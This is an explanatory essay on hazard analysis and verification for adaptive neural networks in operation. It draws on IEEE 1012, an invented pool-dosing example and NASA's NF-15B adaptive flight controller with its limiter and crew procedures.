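# Verifying operating procedures and the operational environment of an adaptive neural network for hazards introduced in use

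## The task: checking the procedures and surroundings of a network that keeps learning

Operation-phase verification is the checking that engineers do on a system after it enters service, and part of it concerns safety. People who run a system write procedures for it and later change them. They move it to new sites, connect it to other machines and use it in ways its designers never planned for. Any of this can create a danger that the original safety analysis missed, so engineers compare the procedures and surroundings with the existing record of dangers and correct the record where it is out of date.

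The comparison is valid only if the software in service is still the software that the engineers analysed. This condition fails for a neural network that keeps learning, because the record describes the network as it was on the day of the analysis, and each week of use can make the running network differ more from that description.

A neural network is a program made of many small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve to give its output. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones. *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002), a report from two NASA research centres, distinguishes pre-trained networks, whose weights stay fixed after training, from online-learning networks, which adapt during operation.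 As a middle course, a developer can freeze the weights, collect data from users for some weeks, retrain the network on those data and release the result.

An adaptive neural network has weights that change after it enters service, either through continuous learning while the system runs or through periodic updates trained on data from use. A fixed network keeps the same weights between releases. A periodically updated network doesn't change between updates, so at the time of an accident it may behave exactly as a fixed network would, even though it adapts over the year. Fixed networks can also become dangerous in use because of drift, which is a change over time in the inputs a network receives or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs.

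### Verification, validation and hazards at a swimming pool

In an invented example, a small neural network sets the chlorine dose at a public swimming pool. Its inputs are the water temperature, a chlorine sensor reading and a count of bathers from the turnstile, and every minute it sends a rate to the dosing pump. It learns continuously, because each hour the program compares the target chlorine level with the level the sensor reported and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

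Suppose the specification sets a maximum pump rate. An engineer who feeds the program thousands of sensor readings and confirms that it never commands a higher rate has done some verification, which checks that the product conforms to its requirements. Validation checks that the product solves the right problem and serves its intended use, which here includes keeping the water fit to swim in on a crowded Saturday. Mackall and colleagues summarize verification as "Build the Product Right" and validation as "Build the Right Product."

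A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm if the circumstances are unfavourable. At the pool, one hazard is too much chlorine in water with people in it. The hazard exists even if nobody has been injured. Risk combines the probability of the bad event with its consequences. The hazard analysis is the maintained record of the hazards, their causes, the controls against them and the evidence that the controls work. One cause in the pool's analysis might be that grime coats the sensor, so the sensor reads low and the network calls for more chlorine than the water needs. The controls are a mechanical limit on the pump and a hand test of the water every morning.

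In the second summer, the manager changes the cleaning routine so that staff stop the circulation for an hour each evening but leave the dosing system on. The sensor then sits in still water while the dosing pump keeps pushing chlorine into a stretch of pipe. When the circulation restarts, a concentrated dose reaches the pool. The new routine introduced this hazard, and an engineer who rechecked the code would find nothing wrong because the program stays within its specification throughout.

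### The five operation tasks in IEEE 1012-2004

The best-known written form of the check is in IEEE 1012, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' standard for software verification and validation (V&V). The 2004 edition (IEEE, 2005) divides the life of software into processes such as development, operation and maintenance, and assigns V&V tasks to each, including five for operation.

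| Task | What the V&V team does | Required inputs | Required outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of new constraints | Examines new operational requirements, platform characteristics or operating conditions to see whether the V&V plan still applies | V&V plan; the new constraints | Task report |
| Operating procedures evaluation | Compares the procedures with the user manuals and with what the system is required to do | Concept documentation; user documentation; operating procedures | Task report; anomaly reports |
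| Hazard analysis | Checks that the procedures and the operational environment introduce no new hazards; updates the hazard analysis | Operating procedures; hazard analysis report | Task report; anomaly reports |
| Security analysis | Checks that changes in the environment introduce no new security risks; re-estimates the remaining risk as interfaces, threats and technology change | New constraints; environmental changes; operating procedures | Task report |
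| Risk analysis | Updates the risk analysis from earlier task reports; recommends ways to eliminate, reduce or mitigate risks | Installation package; proposed changes; hazard analysis report; security analysis; supplier's plans and schedules; operation problem reports; V&V results | Task report; anomaly reports |

The pool's new cleaning routine could pass the operating procedures evaluation if nothing in the manual forbids stopping the circulation. The team should find the danger in the hazard analysis, where it must "verify that the operating procedures and operational environment does not introduce new hazards". The team describes its findings in a task report and uses an anomaly report to record anything that departs from expectations based on the verified products or reference documents.

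The hazard task covers the environment, but neither of its required inputs, the operating procedures and the previous hazard analysis, describes the environment as it is now. The security team gets a list of environmental changes, and the risk team gets problem reports from operation. IEEE lists only the primary inputs and allows others, so a competent team would obtain what it needed. A team that used only the required inputs would have to judge the environment from the procedures and the previous analysis.

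Whether a project must do the hazard analysis depends on the software's integrity level, a grade from 1 to 4 for how much depends on correct operation. At level 4, a failure has grave consequences, including loss of life, and no mitigation is possible. At level 3, the consequences are serious, such as permanent injury, but some mitigation exists. Level 2 covers minor consequences and level 1 negligible ones. The analysis is a minimum task at levels 3 and 4, but its depth varies. For level 4 software, the team might document the analysis formally and consider failures module by module. For level 3, it may look only at significant failures and write them up informally within a design review.

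A second gap follows from this. Criticality analysis, which sets the integrity level, is a development and maintenance task, not one of the five operation tasks. If users come to depend on a program for more serious purposes than its developers intended, its level can become too low, and none of the five tasks directly requires a new one. The level also determines whether a hazard analysis is required.

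Compliance is voluntary, and legal duties after approval come from regulators. IEEE warns that meeting the criteria does not by itself prevent loss of life or other harm.

### From the 2004 edition to the current one

IEEE has replaced the 2004 edition three times. The next edition extended the standard from software to whole systems and hardware, and gave hazard, security and risk analysis a separate annex (IEEE, 2012). IEEE approved the current edition, IEEE 1012-2024, in November 2024 and published it on 22 August 2025 (IEEE, 2025).

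IEEE (2025) keeps much of the 2004 framework. According to its scope statement, the standard still covers operation and maintenance, and still sets minimum tasks for a four-level integrity scheme, with required inputs and outputs for each task. Its keywords include hazard analysis, security analysis, risk analysis and "operating procedure evaluation", so at least four of the five operation tasks seem to have counterparts in the new edition. The keywords also include "adaptive", "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", none of which was a keyword in 2004.

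The keywords suggest attention to the problem, but they don't specify what a V&V team should do about weights that change in service, or whether a software change still counts as maintenance by definition. The 2004 wording remains useful because it is exact enough to test against a learning system, and because the main guidance on neural networks developed around the editions of that period.

### Guidance for neural networks, and an older analysis of operators' work

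That guidance came out of NASA's research on learning flight controllers, which put a neural network aboard the NF-15B research aircraft. The first attempts dealt mostly with networks that had stopped learning. For a pre-trained network, Mackall and colleagues advise engineers to fix the weights before evaluating it and to check that loading it into the aircraft's system has not changed them. For online-learning networks, they add a check on how long the network takes to adapt, but say their treatment is not comprehensive. A year later, in *Verification and validation of neural networks*, Taylor, Darrah and Moats (2003) surveyed the research then in progress. They found several experimental approaches, none dominant, and wrote that traditional assurance methods "fail to account for systems that change after deployment".

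In *Methods and Procedures for the Verification and Validation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Taylor collected the more promising techniques and announced a full guide aligned with the IEEE standard. *Guidance for the Verification and Validation of Neural Networks* (Pullum, Taylor and Darrah, 2007) is that guide. It supplements the 1998 edition of the standard, and its last chapter covers recent changes to the standard.

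They adapted the standard by keeping its skeleton. Their main chapter runs through IEEE's own processes in IEEE's order, operation and maintenance included, so that a practitioner can lay the two books side by side. An earlier chapter takes up the subjects on which a learning system needs more than the standard provides. Hazard analysis is among them, and several others bear directly on operation:

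- Operational monitors, or run-time monitors, are separate components that watch the network in use and warn, limit it or switch it off. Switching off presupposes a fallback, the simpler system or safe state that takes over.
- Stability analysis asks whether learning settles down or whether the weights and outputs can run away.
- Configuration management keeps track of which design and which training produced which network. In conventional software this is bookkeeping. With continuous learning there is, strictly, a new version every time the weights move.
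- Rule extraction turns a trained network into readable if-then rules, which a reviewer can compare with the hazard analysis.

Pullum defends the same approach for AI in general in a later article, *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*. Engineers should treat the AI part as a subsystem and check it and its interfaces as they would any other. The high-level definitions of verification and validation stay the same, but the methods have to go beyond the conventional ones.

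System safety engineers studied operation through operating and support hazard analysis. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists this as a type of system hazard analysis and puts software hazard analysis in a separate group, with types for requirements, design and code. The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, brought back written descriptions of analysis tasks.

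In an operating and support hazard analysis, the analyst writes down each step people take in running, cleaning, testing and repairing the system, and asks what happens if somebody skips it, does it late or does it while another part is still live. At the pool, the list would include "stop the circulation", and the analyst would ask what else is running at that moment and find that the dosing pump is. Engineers usually do this analysis before a system enters service, since its results go into procedures, warnings and training. The IEEE task starts from an existing hazard analysis and a system already at work. The older method is a much better guide to human work, and the IEEE task has the advantage of being done once the procedures are in use, but both take the machine itself as given.

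### A change that nobody proposed

In a 2004 note to the operation task on new constraints, IEEE classified software changes as maintenance activities. This rule is sound for ordinary software, where a proposed change starts the maintenance process. The V&V team treats the change as development, reassesses the integrity level and checks that the change introduces no new hazards. The hazard check requires the proposed changes, the installation package and the hazard analysis report as inputs.

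A network under continuous learning changes during operation without anyone proposing the change, so the maintenance checks may never start. This is an inference from IEEE's wording that other parts of the text support, though IEEE does not draw the conclusion itself.

The hazard task examines something different in each phase: the code during implementation, the installation procedures and environment at installation, the operating procedures and environment in operation, and the modifications in maintenance. Between installation and the next proposed modification, no hazard task examines the software itself. At installation the team also confirms that the installed software corresponds to the software that went through V&V, but the pool's network keeps learning, so by the evening of opening day the two already differ slightly. Every V&V plan must contain a policy on repeating a task when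 its inputs change, but this does not help much, because the required inputs of the operation hazard task are the procedures and the hazard analysis report, and neither changes when the weights do.

A control engineer might regard the weights as working data rather than software, like the temperature a thermostat holds in memory, because the code for the learning rule stays the same. The program normally reaches the same state if it starts from the same weights and receives the same history of inputs. This view has some merit, but it means that V&V during development must cover every set of weights the learning rule could reach under any history of inputs in service. That may be feasible for a small network with hard bounds on its weights, but it looks infeasible for a large one. *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, a paper on a neural-network flight controller, accepts this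 burden for safety-critical uses and requires engineers to observe, diagnose, accommodate and understand the mechanisms of change before deployment.

Anomalies that turn up in operation can also lead to maintenance, because the team has to evaluate them, but somebody must notice them first. A chlorine dose that rises by one per cent a week could pass for normal all season. The IEEE standard allows extra inputs and lists performance monitoring among its optional tasks, so a project can close the gap within the standard but isn't required to.

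Periodic updates are easier to assess because somebody decides to release the new weights, which provides a specific change to check and a definite point at which to check it. This works only if the organisation treats retraining as a software change rather than a routine data refresh.

### Where hazards in use come from

At time *t* the network receives an input *x*ₜ and, with weights *w*ₜ, returns an output *y*ₜ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *w*ₜ). The engineers analysed the network with its weights at release, *f*(*x*, *w*₀), on the inputs they expected, assuming that people would handle the outputs as expected. The weights, the inputs and the way people handle the outputs can each change after release, and the hazards that appear only in use can be sorted by which of these has changed.

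Operating procedures are the written steps and limits that operators, supervisors and maintainers follow. They can change while the network stays the same, as the evening cleaning routine did. A careful reader can find signs of the resulting hazard in the new written procedure before anyone gets hurt.

Hazards from the environment enter the network through *x*ₜ or come from something that *x*ₜ leaves out. Suppose the owners fit the pool with a roof that opens. Sunlight breaks down chlorine, so on bright days the pool now needs a higher dose for the same crowd and temperature, but the network has no light sensor. This is drift, and it would affect a fixed network as much as an adaptive one.

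The network's own learning moves *w*ₜ away from *w*₀. When grime coats the sensor, any controller that relies on the reading will overdose, whether or not it learns. If the controller's weights are fixed, the overdosing stops once somebody cleans the sensor. A learning network's weights have been adjusting to false readings for weeks, so it keeps overdosing for a time after the cleaning.

The way people work also changes, and no document records it. After a year in which the morning hand test has always agreed with the sensor, attendants rush the test or copy the previous day's figure. The written procedure is unchanged and the logbook is full, but the test no longer works as a control.

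Feedback occurs when the network's outputs alter its later inputs, so that *x*ₜ₊₁ depends on *y*ₜ. If the network adds a lot of chlorine every day, the pool's records contain no days with low doses, and training on those records can never show that less chlorine would have been enough. A fixed network can also affect its own inputs, but in an adaptive network the altered inputs then change the weights, and the effect can compound.

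Broadly defined, the operational environment is everything the system meets in use: physical conditions, other systems, operators, users and the data they produce. Under this definition, IEEE's hazard task already covers changes in people and many feedback effects, and only the network's own learning is clearly outside it. Separating the sources is still useful because an auditor needs different methods to gather evidence for each, such as reading a procedure or watching an attendant at work.

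To find out whether learning contributed to an incident, an engineer can replay the recorded inputs through the network with its release weights, *w*₀. If the dangerous output disappears, the changed weights contributed to it. The test needs a saved copy of *w*₀ and a log of the inputs. Feedback makes the result harder to interpret, because the changed network's own outputs helped produce the logged inputs. Most real incidents will have more than one source. The dirty sensor, for example, became a hazard because staff neglected it, and learning then prolonged the harm.

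### The fields of a hazard entry

Each entry in a hazard analysis needs six fields if the system changes in use. The right-hand column shows these fields completed for the pool.

| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The condition that can lead to harm | Chlorine above the safe limit while people are swimming |
| Cause | How the condition arises, with its source or sources | A dirty sensor reads low (people, environment); the weights adjust to the false readings (learning) |
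| Operating conditions | When the entry applies | Pool open, learning switched on |
| Control | What prevents the harm or limits it | Mechanical limit on the pump; morning hand test; fallback to a fixed dose if test and sensor disagree |
| Evidence | Why anyone should believe the control works, with the date and the weights in use at the time | Bench test of the pump limit; a second attendant's repeat of the hand test once a month |
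| Assumption to watch | What must stay true for the evidence to hold, and who checks it | Test and sensor agree to within 0.5 milligrams per litre; the duty manager reviews the gap weekly |

Conventional analyses have most of these fields in some form. The last field was added because of the gap between operation and maintenance. A reading outside the stated margin reopens the entry in the hazard analysis, even if nobody has proposed a change to the software. This works only if a person or an instrument can measure the assumption, so an assumption such as "the network continues to perform well" is too vague to use.

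Evidence also needs to be recorded with its date and the network's weights, because learning can make some of it out of date. The bench test of the pump limit stays valid whatever the network learns, because the limit is mechanical. A test showing that the network doses sensibly on crowded days is evidence about one set of weights, and it weakens as learning changes them. If the network is updated periodically, the entry can cite a release number, but if it learns continuously, the entry has to state the range of weights or behaviour within which the evidence counts and how to tell when the network has left that range.

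## NASA's NF-15B: limits and crew procedures before the network flew

The NF-15B is the historical case closest to the NASA guidance, which grew out of the same research. Its neural network kept learning in flight, changing its weights up to 80 times a second with a pilot at the controls. NASA wanted aircraft to stay flyable after damage such as a jammed tail surface. The controller described here first flew in early 2006, and an improved version followed. Because nobody could inspect in advance the weights the network would learn in flight, the engineers relied partly on limits in software and partly on rules for the crew.

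### The aircraft and its controller

The NF-15B was a heavily modified early F-15B with two extra small wings, called canards, ahead of the main wings (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007, *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*). It had no mechanical linkage between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces. Instead, a flight control system with four parallel channels moved them, so a fault in one channel need not reach the tail. The network ran in an added research computer with only one channel. This simplified the hardware and software but added risk because the computer had no backup (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009, *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*).

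When the pilot moved the stick, a reference model calculated how an aircraft with good handling would rotate in response. For roll, the model was a first-order lag, τṗ + p = Kδ, where δ is the sideways stick position, p the desired roll rate, ṗ its rate of change, K the roll rate per inch of stick and τ a time constant. If the pilot holds the stick to one side, p moves towards Kδ and covers about 63% of the difference in τ seconds. The pitch model was second-order, with its own frequency and damping.

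Dynamic inversion then calculated which surface positions would produce that motion. The flight computers held a simplified model of the aircraft, ẋ = Ax + Bu, in which x is the aircraft's state (its rotation rates, for example), u is the surface positions, and A and B are tables of numbers describing how the aircraft responds to each. Setting ẋ to the commanded acceleration a and solving for u gives u = B⁻¹(a − Ax).

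The aircraft would match the reference model's response if the controller's model of the aircraft were exact. No such model is exact, so a conventional feedback loop measured the difference between the two responses and added a correction based on the error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The network was meant to learn the error that remained. That error is large when a stabilator, one of the two moving tail surfaces, jams. According to Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, a pitch command then produces half the expected pitching moment and a significant roll.

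In a project summary written before the flights, NASA explained that software would simulate a jammed tail surface by holding the surface at a chosen position, and that pilots would try every such failure in the simulator first. The other kind of simulated failure changed the canards' response and made the aircraft less stable in pitch.

### The learning rule

In the 2006 version, three small networks served roll, pitch and yaw, with six, seven and ten inputs. Each input had one weight, so everything the system could learn came down to 23 numbers. A network's output was the weighted sum of its inputs, U = Wᵀφ, and the weights changed by the rule

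Ẇ = −G(Zφ + L|Z|W)

- W is the list of weights in one network, Ẇ is its rate of change, and the raised T in Wᵀ means that each weight multiplies its own input before the products are added.
- φ is the list of inputs, such as the angle of attack, the commanded acceleration and a constant.
- U is the network's correction, an angular acceleration that the controller subtracts from its command.
- Z is the learning signal. It combines the tracking error (the reference model's rotation rate minus the aircraft's) with the error's accumulated total and, in the general form of the rule, its rate of change. |Z| is its size without the sign.
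- G is the adaptation gain, which sets how fast the weights move.
- L is the error-modification gain, which pulls the weights back towards zero.

If the nose rises more slowly than in the reference model, Z is positive, so a weight on a positive input falls, and U falls with it. Because the controller subtracts U, the command to the tail gets stronger.

The term with L stops this from continuing forever. If the input and the sign of the error stay constant, a weight settles where Ẇ = 0, at −φ/L for a positive error and φ/L for a negative one. Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues describe a squashing function that keeps the inputs between −1 and 1, so no weight can settle further than 1/L from zero.

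The engineers also put hard limits on the weights and added dead zones, bands of small error within which learning stops. The dead zones were meant to keep the network from learning during ordinary flying. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, reports that the engineers flew an undamaged aircraft in the simulator, recorded the errors and set the dead zones at 120% of those errors.

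### What the stability proof covers

Burken and colleagues cite a Lyapunov proof for this design and state that it bounds the tracking error and the network weights. Such a proof defines a quantity, V, that behaves like stored energy and grows with the tracking error and with the distance of the weights from their ideal values. If V must fall whenever it is above some level, the error and the weights cannot grow without limit.

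The result depends on assumptions that Rysdyk and Calise (2005) set out for this type of controller in *Robust Nonlinear Adaptive Flight Control for Consistent Handling Qualities*. They assume that the pilot's command and its first two derivatives are bounded. They also require the loop from network output to error to be a contraction, meaning that any difference shrinks on each pass, because the network's output changes the surface command, which in turn changes the error the network is meant to cancel.

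The case of a single control surface illustrates this requirement. Let r be the surface's real effect divided by its effect in the onboard model. A command c produces an acceleration rc, so the error is (r − 1)c, and the loop contracts only if r lies between 0 and 2. The model must therefore have the direction of the effect right and must not underestimate its strength by half or more. A jammed stabilator that halves the pitching moment gives r = 0.5, which meets this condition. But the jam also rolls the aircraft, which the single-surface condition does not cover.

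Even if the proof's assumptions hold, a bounded error may still be larger than the airframe can withstand or the pilot can manage. The proof concerns a set of equations, which can easily omit features of the real aircraft, such as the delay of four to five computing frames (50 to 62 milliseconds) between the research computer and the flight computers. The proof also no longer applies if the computer stops executing the learning rule.

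The project tried to use Lyapunov methods in its verification, but Burken and Larson (2009) record in *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* that the attempt "was not conclusive". Later, in *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, Tiwari applied automated proof tools to a mathematical model of this kind of controller, with the damage represented as an unknown term. He notes that the tools of the time could fail on models with as few as five variables, and that errors made in turning a design into software are a separate problem. He also cites the 1967 crash of the X-15 rocket plane as a warning of what can happen when adaptive control excites motions that the model omits.

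Burken and Larson report that the engineers verified the system by limiting the size of the signals the research computer could send to the flight controls, rather than by a proof.

### A sudden full command

The worst case on the engineers' list was a hardover, a rapid and sustained command that drives a control surface in one direction. They assumed that the single-channel computer could produce one at any moment, whether from a broken circuit, a programming error or a network that had learned badly. The aircraft would respond in much the same way to each. This approach was sensible for a learning system because the analysis didn't have to predict the network's weights.

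The pilots required that, if the network disengaged for any reason, the aircraft's acceleration stay within 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways of its value in trimmed flight, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity.

The original protection was a set of envelope limits on about 18 quantities, including speed, altitude, rotation rates, acceleration and stick position. The crew chose between two main envelopes. The narrower one allowed vertical accelerations from −1 to 2.1 g and roll rates up to 75 degrees per second, and the wider one allowed −2 to 5 g and up to 300 degrees per second. If any quantity left its range, the flight computers disengaged the network and returned to the conventional control laws.

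Larson and colleagues tested the limits in simulation by inserting a nose-up hardover. The limits disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft was already rotating, and its momentum carried it to a peak of about 10.5 g. Their table of limits stops at 5 g, and they do not explain the difference. A delay in the trip or another simulator setting could account for it. In a second run, with a hardover in roll, the lateral acceleration did not reach its threshold, so the limits never tripped and the faulty computer stayed in control.

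Both failures occurred because the envelope limits measured the aircraft's response, which lags behind the computer's commands. A threshold low enough to catch the nose-up fault in time would also have prevented ordinary manoeuvres. The engineers needed to monitor the commands themselves, and the floating limiter they built to do this held the excursion to about 2.3 g. If that figure is the total load, as the 10.5 g peak appears to be, the change from level flight was about 1.3 g and met the pilots' standard.

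### How the floating limiter works

A fixed cap on the network's command would not have been enough, because the network may need a large, lasting correction to rebalance the aircraft after a tail surface jams. A cap that allows this correction also allows a hardover of the same size. The correction builds slowly and a hardover is sudden, so the limiter allows large changes in the command only when they happen slowly.

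Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004), in *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, give the formulas. For a command s at frame n,

upper(n) = min{s(n) + Δ, upper(n−1) + RT}

lower(n) = max{s(n) − Δ, lower(n−1) − RT}

where Δ is the margin on each side of the command, R is the fastest rate at which a bound may move outwards (the drift rate) and T is the length of a frame, 0.0125 seconds. In operation the limiter goes through these steps:

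1. In each frame, the flight computers read the network's command for roll, pitch and yaw and move the bounds of each window.
2. A command inside its window passes unchanged, however fast it is moving.
3. If a command reaches a bound, the flight computers substitute the value of the bound. They also signal the network to stop learning and start a persistence counter.
4. If the command comes back inside, the counter returns to zero. If it stays at the bound for the full persistence time, the network disengages and the conventional laws take over through a one-second fade.
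5. A command that crosses a separate, fixed range limit disengages the network at once.

The signal to stop learning matters because a clipped command leaves an error uncorrected. If the network kept learning, that error would push its weights further in the same direction.

Larson and colleagues publish the constants. These are the values for pitch, with drift rates for a stabilator jammed at its trim position:

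| Constant | Value |
|---|---|
| Delta (Δ) | 52 deg/s² |
| Drift rate before any simulated failure | 1 deg/s³ |
| Drift rate in the 3-second transition after a failure | 50 deg/s³ |
| Drift rate once the failure has settled | 90 deg/s³ |
| Persistence time | 0.10 s |
| Range limit | 300 deg/s² |

Suppose the aircraft is flying level with no simulated failure and the network's pitch command is zero. The window runs from −52 to 52 deg/s². The research computer then fails and commands 250 deg/s² nose-up, which is inside the range limit. The flight computers pass on about 52. Over the next eight frames the upper bound rises by 0.1 deg/s², then the persistence time runs out and the network disengages. If the aircraft followed the limited command exactly, it would gain about 5 degrees per second of pitch rate in that tenth of a second, compared with 25 without the limiter. The fade lasts ten times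 as long as the persistence time, so a good part of what the crew feels probably comes after the network disengages.

This calculation takes delta (52 deg/s²) as half the width of the window, because Napolitano and colleagues add it to the command for one bound and subtract it for the other. The whole window is therefore 104 deg/s² wide. Larson and colleagues give the constant without defining it. If the flight software used 52 deg/s² as the full width, the command would stop at 26 deg/s² and the gain in pitch rate would be about half as large.

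The three drift rates reflect conflicting demands on the limiter. With no failure present, the network should be doing almost nothing, so the engineers could keep the window nearly still. After a failure, the network has to make substantial corrections, and the window has to move fast enough to let them through. At 1 deg/s³, a legitimate correction of 100 deg/s² would need most of a minute to pass.

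A faster window makes a gradual fault harder to detect. With the published constants, a command that starts climbing when the stabilator jams could rise at 50 deg/s³ for three seconds and at 90 deg/s³ after that, reaching the range limit in about 4.7 seconds without touching the window. Napolitano and colleagues added the range limit because they saw that the floating bounds would miss a slowly growing signal. Unlike a hardover, such a fault also gives the pilot and the envelope limits time to act.

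The window also allows rapid reversals, on the reasoning that a command that keeps changing direction never pushes one way long enough to do harm. An oscillation of that kind later troubled the pilots in flight.

The limiter that flew was simpler than the monitors the researchers had considered. Napolitano and colleagues began with 36 signals, including the sum of the weights and statistical measures of the tracking error, and found none of them redundant. In one simulated failure, the network's output triggered the alarm but the sum of the weights did not, and in another the reverse happened. They still cut the list to six to make the monitor simpler and easier to validate. The flight limiter applied its window to the three network commands. Engineers must also verify the monitor's own software, so a less sensitive monitor that they can test thoroughly may be the better choice.

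### Loads on the airframe

Acceleration is only a partial guide to whether an aircraft will break, because a jammed stabilator forces the other control surfaces into unusual combinations that can overload one part of the structure while the g-meter reads normally. In one flight configuration, with the left stabilator 4 degrees from trim, the right one moved 3 degrees further to hold the pitch and each aileron moved more than 5 degrees to stop the roll.

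The engineers first wanted to monitor loads on board, but the loads model was too big for the flight computer's memory, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*. The engineers instead used the model on the ground to predict loads before each flight and monitor them from the control room. For the 2006 flights, they chose only manoeuvres whose predicted worst-case load was within 70% of the design limit load, the highest load the structure is meant to carry in service. They later judged that the model would not have been accurate enough for use on board, because they had to keep adjusting its limits after comparing it with measurements.

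Larson and colleagues describe how the team tested the improved controller by simulating demanding manoeuvres (full rolls at half stick, 4 g turns and 3 g rolling reversals) with hardovers. They ran a separate simulation for a hardover at each 0.5-second interval, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. If the load on any part of the structure exceeded 80% of its limit in any run, the crew did not fly that test condition unless further analysis cleared it.

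In one of these runs, with the canards set to destabilise the aircraft and the limiter off, the hardover produced a peak of 11 g and more than 200% of the design limit load on the forward fuselage. With the limiter on, the peak was about 2.5 g and the loads were well below 80%. With a stabilator jammed at trim, the limiter reduced the peak from 8.5 g to about 2.5 g.

With one fault every half second, the runs sampled each cycle of the aircraft's natural pitching motion about six times. In the 2006 flight data, that motion with a jammed stabilator was about 2.1 radians per second, or one cycle in three seconds. The spacing looks coarse for roll, which responds much faster, with a time constant of around a quarter of a second. The 20% margin was meant to cover uncertainty in the loads model and the adaptive algorithm, and it would also have to cover the uncertainty from this spacing.

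The 80% rule had an exception. The standard runs used pre-programmed stick movements, which do not respond to what the aircraft is doing. If these seemed to have partly caused a high load, the team repeated the run with stick movements recorded from a real pilot, and flew the condition if the result was 80% or less. This is reasonable because a pilot does react, but the evidence for structural safety in those conditions then assumes that the pilot handles the aircraft much as the recorded one did. In the terms of the hazard entries described earlier, this is an assumption to watch.

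Most of the evidence stays valid while the network's weights change, which is rare for a learning system. This is because a hardover test, like the bench test of the pool's pump limit, shows what happens in the worst case. The result does depend on the limiter's constants, which the engineers could change through configuration files without recompiling the software. This made tuning quick but also made it possible to fly with the wrong values. All four channels therefore checked the file against a checksum, a number computed from its contents, and locked out the research mode if it did not match.

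Bomben and colleagues found that the ailerons were stronger than the actuators that moved them, so an actuator would give way before the aileron did. Loads in flight mostly stayed below 70% but reached 84% on the ailerons, where an overshoot mattered least. The stabilators lacked this protection, and a hard enough command could damage them.

### What the crew had to do

The experiment's controls had to fit into the existing cockpit display and avionics software. The crew used separate menus to choose the envelope limits, the simulated failure and the network. Engaging the system with a failure selected took up to 14 switch and button actions, according to a paper by Bomben and colleagues whose lead authors were project pilots. The menus allowed about 450 configurations. Testing all of them on the ground would have required a very large programme, so the team approved a small subset with 13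 simulated failures and two network settings, learning on and learning off.

The software still offered the other configurations, but a procedure called challenge and response kept the crew from selecting them. The control room cleared the pilot or the flight test engineer before each selection. The crew member confirmed the choice aloud, and the control room checked it against data from the aircraft. Bomben and colleagues write that simulator practice made the sequence seem intuitive, and that the procedure gave the required protection against selecting the wrong mode.

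The second check is worth having, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. If a trained pilot gets one action in a thousand wrong, the 14 actions in each engagement carry a 1.4% chance of at least one slip. If the control room catches nine slips in ten, the chance of an uncaught slip falls to about 0.14%. The check would not catch a mistake in the test plan, because the crew and the control room would both be following the same wrong card.

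The control room's displays were part of this control. Larson and colleagues describe pages that showed the selected options, the network's commands and the weights for each axis. An exceeded limit turned red and stayed red until the pilot reset it, and a flashing signal warned the engineers if a page stopped receiving new data. Without that warning, the engineers could have relied on a frozen screen to confirm a selection that the pilot had since changed.

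Other rules came from the limiter. The pilot could pull the stick back no faster than the limiter's window could drift. Larson and colleagues call this a reasonable compromise because it still allowed normal manoeuvres such as a steadily tightening turn. But the drift rate applies to the network's command and is measured in degrees per second cubed, which pilots cannot read off an instrument. They presumably learned the right pace by feel in the simulator.

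The NF-15B kept two ship widths from other aircraft in formation, farther than normal, in case the network disengaged unexpectedly and the NF-15B lurched. The team also ruled out larger simulated failures because the return to the conventional control laws would have been too violent if a fault or another aircraft's wake had triggered it. In both cases, switching back was itself a hazard, and how dangerous it was depended on what was flying nearby.

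An operating and support hazard analysis of these procedures gives the following:

| Procedure | If the crew gets it wrong | Automatic protection |
|---|---|---|
| Select limits, failure and network, with a control-room check at each step | The aircraft flies in a configuration that the team has not tested | Envelope limits and floating limiter |
| Pull the stick no faster than the limiter can follow | The limiter holds back the network's command and may disengage it in mid-manoeuvre | The limiter |
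| Keep two ship widths from the other aircraft | A disengagement leaves less room to recover | None described |
| Use a work-around for a known software defect | The defect takes effect | Depends on the defect |

The stick rule is the least serious of the four to break, because the crew loses a test point but the limiter still protects the airframe. An error in the selection procedure is more serious, because a crew that picks the wider envelope by mistake also loosens one of the protections against its other mistakes.

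### Work-arounds for known defects

Before flight, the developers supplied a set of test inputs and expected outputs for each new network. Engineers ran these test cases in the design program, again after automatic translation into C, and a third time on the research computer connected to simulated aircraft data lines. A formal plan then listed every requirement, and a test conductor and a witness marked each result as a pass or a fail.

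Failed tests led to discrepancy reports, which the team sorted into required fixes, minor limitations and procedural work-arounds. New configuration files corrected some defects. Others would have needed a new version of the flight program, and Larson and colleagues report that the team considered these minor and used procedures to work around them. In ground simulation of the earlier version, pilots had found several places where the cockpit interface departed from its specification, and the project decided to tolerate those too rather than spend its limited resources on corrections.

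This kind of work-around makes the crew responsible for controlling the hazard. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a display keeps showing the old envelope limits after a change until the pilot presses a button twice. Correcting the software would remove the cause, whereas a checklist line only adds a control, which works only if the crew carries it out every time, even when they are busy with another problem. The entry in the hazard analysis should therefore stay open, with the checklist line listed as its control and some evidence that crews follow it.

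The work-arounds may well have left less residual risk than a hurried correction would have. A new flight program would have needed fresh testing and could have introduced new defects, whereas everyone involved understood the known ones. The extra work also fell to a few test pilots who were unusually well placed to do it, because they had trained on these functions in the simulator and engineers watched each selection.

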